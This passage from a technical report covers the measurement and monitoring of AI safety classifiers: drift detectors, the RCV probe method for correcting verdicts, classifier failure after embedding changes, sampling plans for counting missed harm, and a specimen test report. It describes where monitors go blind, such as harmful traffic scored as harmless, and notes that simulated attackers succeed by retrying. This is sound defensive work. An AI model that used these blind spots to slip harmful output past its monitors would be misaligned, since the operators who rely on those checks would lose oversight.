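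Another way to limit false alarms is to treat monitoring as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the scores have changed. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, the chance of reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. Leong's version had to estimate what normal scores look like, which weakens this guarantee. Given the same information about normal traffic, the KS test detected changes faster, after an average of 28 prompts compared with 36 for the betting method.

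A related method, which runs many such bets at once, raised false alarms in no more than 1% of harmless streams but was much less sensitive for some classifiers. When 20% of Llama Guard's traffic was new, this method detected 13% of the changes, compared with 97% for the KS test.

A monitor that tracks a classifier's scores cannot detect harmful traffic that gets the same scores as harmless traffic. In 38 of 40 runs with attacks that DeBERTa had misclassified, the monitor on DeBERTa's own scores failed to detect the change in traffic.

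### Can a second model tell when a verdict is wrong?

A classifier's internal states may contain information that its verdict doesn't use. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained activation probes on these states to estimate whether each verdict agrees with the operator's own policy. Their method (RCV) works in four steps:

1. Have people or a language model label examples under the operator's policy.
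2. Train one probe on items the classifier called safe and another on items it called unsafe.
3. For each new verdict, use the matching probe to estimate the probability that it is correct.
4. If the probability is below one half, reverse the verdict.

There are two probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. In all 60 comparisons, using two probes gave better agreement with the policy than using one.

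| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with the policy | Missed harm that RCV caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 79% → 92% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86% → 93% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 91% → 93% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 90% → 93% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92% → 94% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
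| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93% → 95% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |

At its best, RCV caught 81% of the harm that Beaver had missed, but it raised almost five times as many false alarms. That would be a poor trade for most products, where harm is rare. The results for Llama Guard and WildGuard on WildGuardMix are more encouraging, because RCV caught more missed harm and blocked fewer harmless items.

GPT-5-Nano, a language model, used the policy to label both the training and the test examples. This favours RCV. When Sandoval and Topcu used human labels for the test instead, agreement improved in four of the six rows.

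In a separate experiment, the researchers used the same probes to detect new kinds of harm. They kept ten harm categories out of the probes' training, then added one at a time to WildGuardMix traffic judged by Llama Guard 3. The new category's share of traffic rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had passed since the category first appeared, and around 420 of them belonged to it.

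A KS test on the classifier's scores also detected the change in all 100 runs. Its alarms came slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but it raised no false alarms on 90 harmless streams, while RCV raised 14. When used only as an alarm, RCV has no clear advantage over the simpler test.

RCV also lets an operator update the probes after an alarm without retraining the classifier. In 79 of 100 cases, an update met the required standard within the labelling budget, with a median of 600 labels. But the update improved recall in only 44 of those 79, so in many cases the old probes were probably already adequate.

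Both studies added far more harmful material than most products receive. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and the rate rises tenfold, harmful messages still make up only 0.1% of traffic. Monitors like these may detect a large group of new users or a software fault, but they could easily miss a serious increase in rare harm.

### What happens when the protected model changes?

An update to the protected model can change an activation probe's results even if the traffic stays the same. A classifier that reads text embeddings has the same problem when the embedding model changes.

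In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes by adding random noise to the embeddings of online comments. They then tested a toxicity classifier trained on the original embeddings, without retraining it. At a noise level of 0.02, its AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched only that measure could have missed the failure. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its wrong answers.

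Under the researchers' formula, this noise turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, although they describe the turn as about one degree. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the total length of the noise is about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896}$, or 0.6, compared with a length of 1 for the original embedding.

Random noise may also be a poor imitation of a real update, as the researchers acknowledge. A real update could change similar texts in similar ways and leave much of the information a classifier needs intact, or it could rearrange the embeddings completely. The study gives good reason not to trust confidence as a warning sign, but it doesn't show how much damage a typical update does. An operator can measure the damage from a particular update by running the old classifier with the new model on a fixed set of labelled conversations before releasing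 the model.

### How many unflagged conversations do people have to label?

People can measure missed harm directly only by labeling conversations that the classifier did not flag. Suppose a product has 100 million conversations a month, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones. Almost all conversations are unflagged, so the 1,000 misses amount to about one in 100,000 unflagged conversations.

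If reviewers label a random sample of $n$ unflagged conversations, they will find on average $n/100{,}000$ misses. If they find $x$ misses, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate. To estimate the total to within 50%, they need to find about 15 misses, which takes roughly 1.5 million labels. At one minute each, that is more than 25,000 hours of work.

Sampling by score reduces this number. The operator divides unflagged conversations into groups by score and labels a larger share of the high-scoring ones. If group $h$ has $N_h$ conversations and reviewers find $x_h$ misses among the $n_h$ they label, the estimated total is:

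$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h \frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose the misses are concentrated in the highest-scoring group:

| Group of unflagged conversations | Conversations | Actual misses | Labelled | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% of scores | 1 million | 900 | 40,000 | 36 |
| Next 9% | 9 million | 90 | 40,000 | 0.4 |
| Lowest 90% | 90 million | 10 | 40,000 | 0.004 |

This design gives about the same margin of error with 120,000 labels, or 2,000 hours of work, roughly one-thirteenth of what random sampling needs.

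The saving depends on how well the scores rank missed harm. If reviewers find nothing in the lowest group, the rule of three shows only that its miss rate is probably below 3 in 40,000. That still allows up to 6,750 misses among 90 million conversations, far more than the 1,000 the operator is trying to count. A new kind of harm that the classifier scores as clearly safe would be in this group. Ranking the conversations with a different model helps if that model makes different mistakes.

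A language model can also do the first round of labelling, as in the Ash audit, but people then have to check some of the conversations it passed. Reviewers would still read many private conversations, so the privacy safeguards for test sets apply here too.

### A specimen test report

The example below is for an imaginary chat product that shows replies as it generates them. The numbers are invented, but the totals match the sampling example. "Exposure" counts harmful tokens shown before the system acts, including those in replies it never stops.

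| What to state | Specimen entry | How the operator measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Classifier 14, model 6, policy of October 1, threshold 0.82 | Release records |
| Traffic covered | 100 million conversations in October; excludes temporary chats and 18% of users who opted out | Live logs |
| Flag rate | 0.05% of conversations (50,000) | Live logs |
| Precision | 18% (16–20%) | People labelled 1,000 random flagged conversations |
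| Missed harm | 1,000 conversations (500–1,500), if the scores rank misses well | People labelled 120,000 unflagged conversations, sampled by score |
| Prevalence | About 1 in 10,000 | Correct flags plus estimated misses |
| Recall | About 90% (85–95%) | Correct flags divided by all estimated harm |
| False positive rate | 0.041% of harmless conversations | Wrong flags divided by all harmless conversations |
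| Most affected group | 1.9% of harmless nursing conversations flagged | Separate sample by topic |
| Unfamiliar data | AUC of 0.91 | Leave-one-dataset-out testing |
| Long conversations | Recall of 81% above 50 messages | Labelled test set |
| Exposure | 58 tokens on average: 20 when caught, 400 when missed | Replayed harmful replies |
| Added delay at peak load | Median 0.04 seconds; slowest 1% at least 0.6 seconds | Live measurement |
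| Retries | 22% of blocked users tried again; 14% of simulated attackers succeeded within ten attempts | Staged release; simulated attackers |
| Monitoring | Detects a change in 5% of traffic within 2,000 conversations; two false alarms a month | Artificial changes added to stored traffic |
| Agreement between reviewers | 92% | Two people labelled the same 1,000 conversations |
| Not tested | Attached files, voice and languages other than English | List of exclusions |
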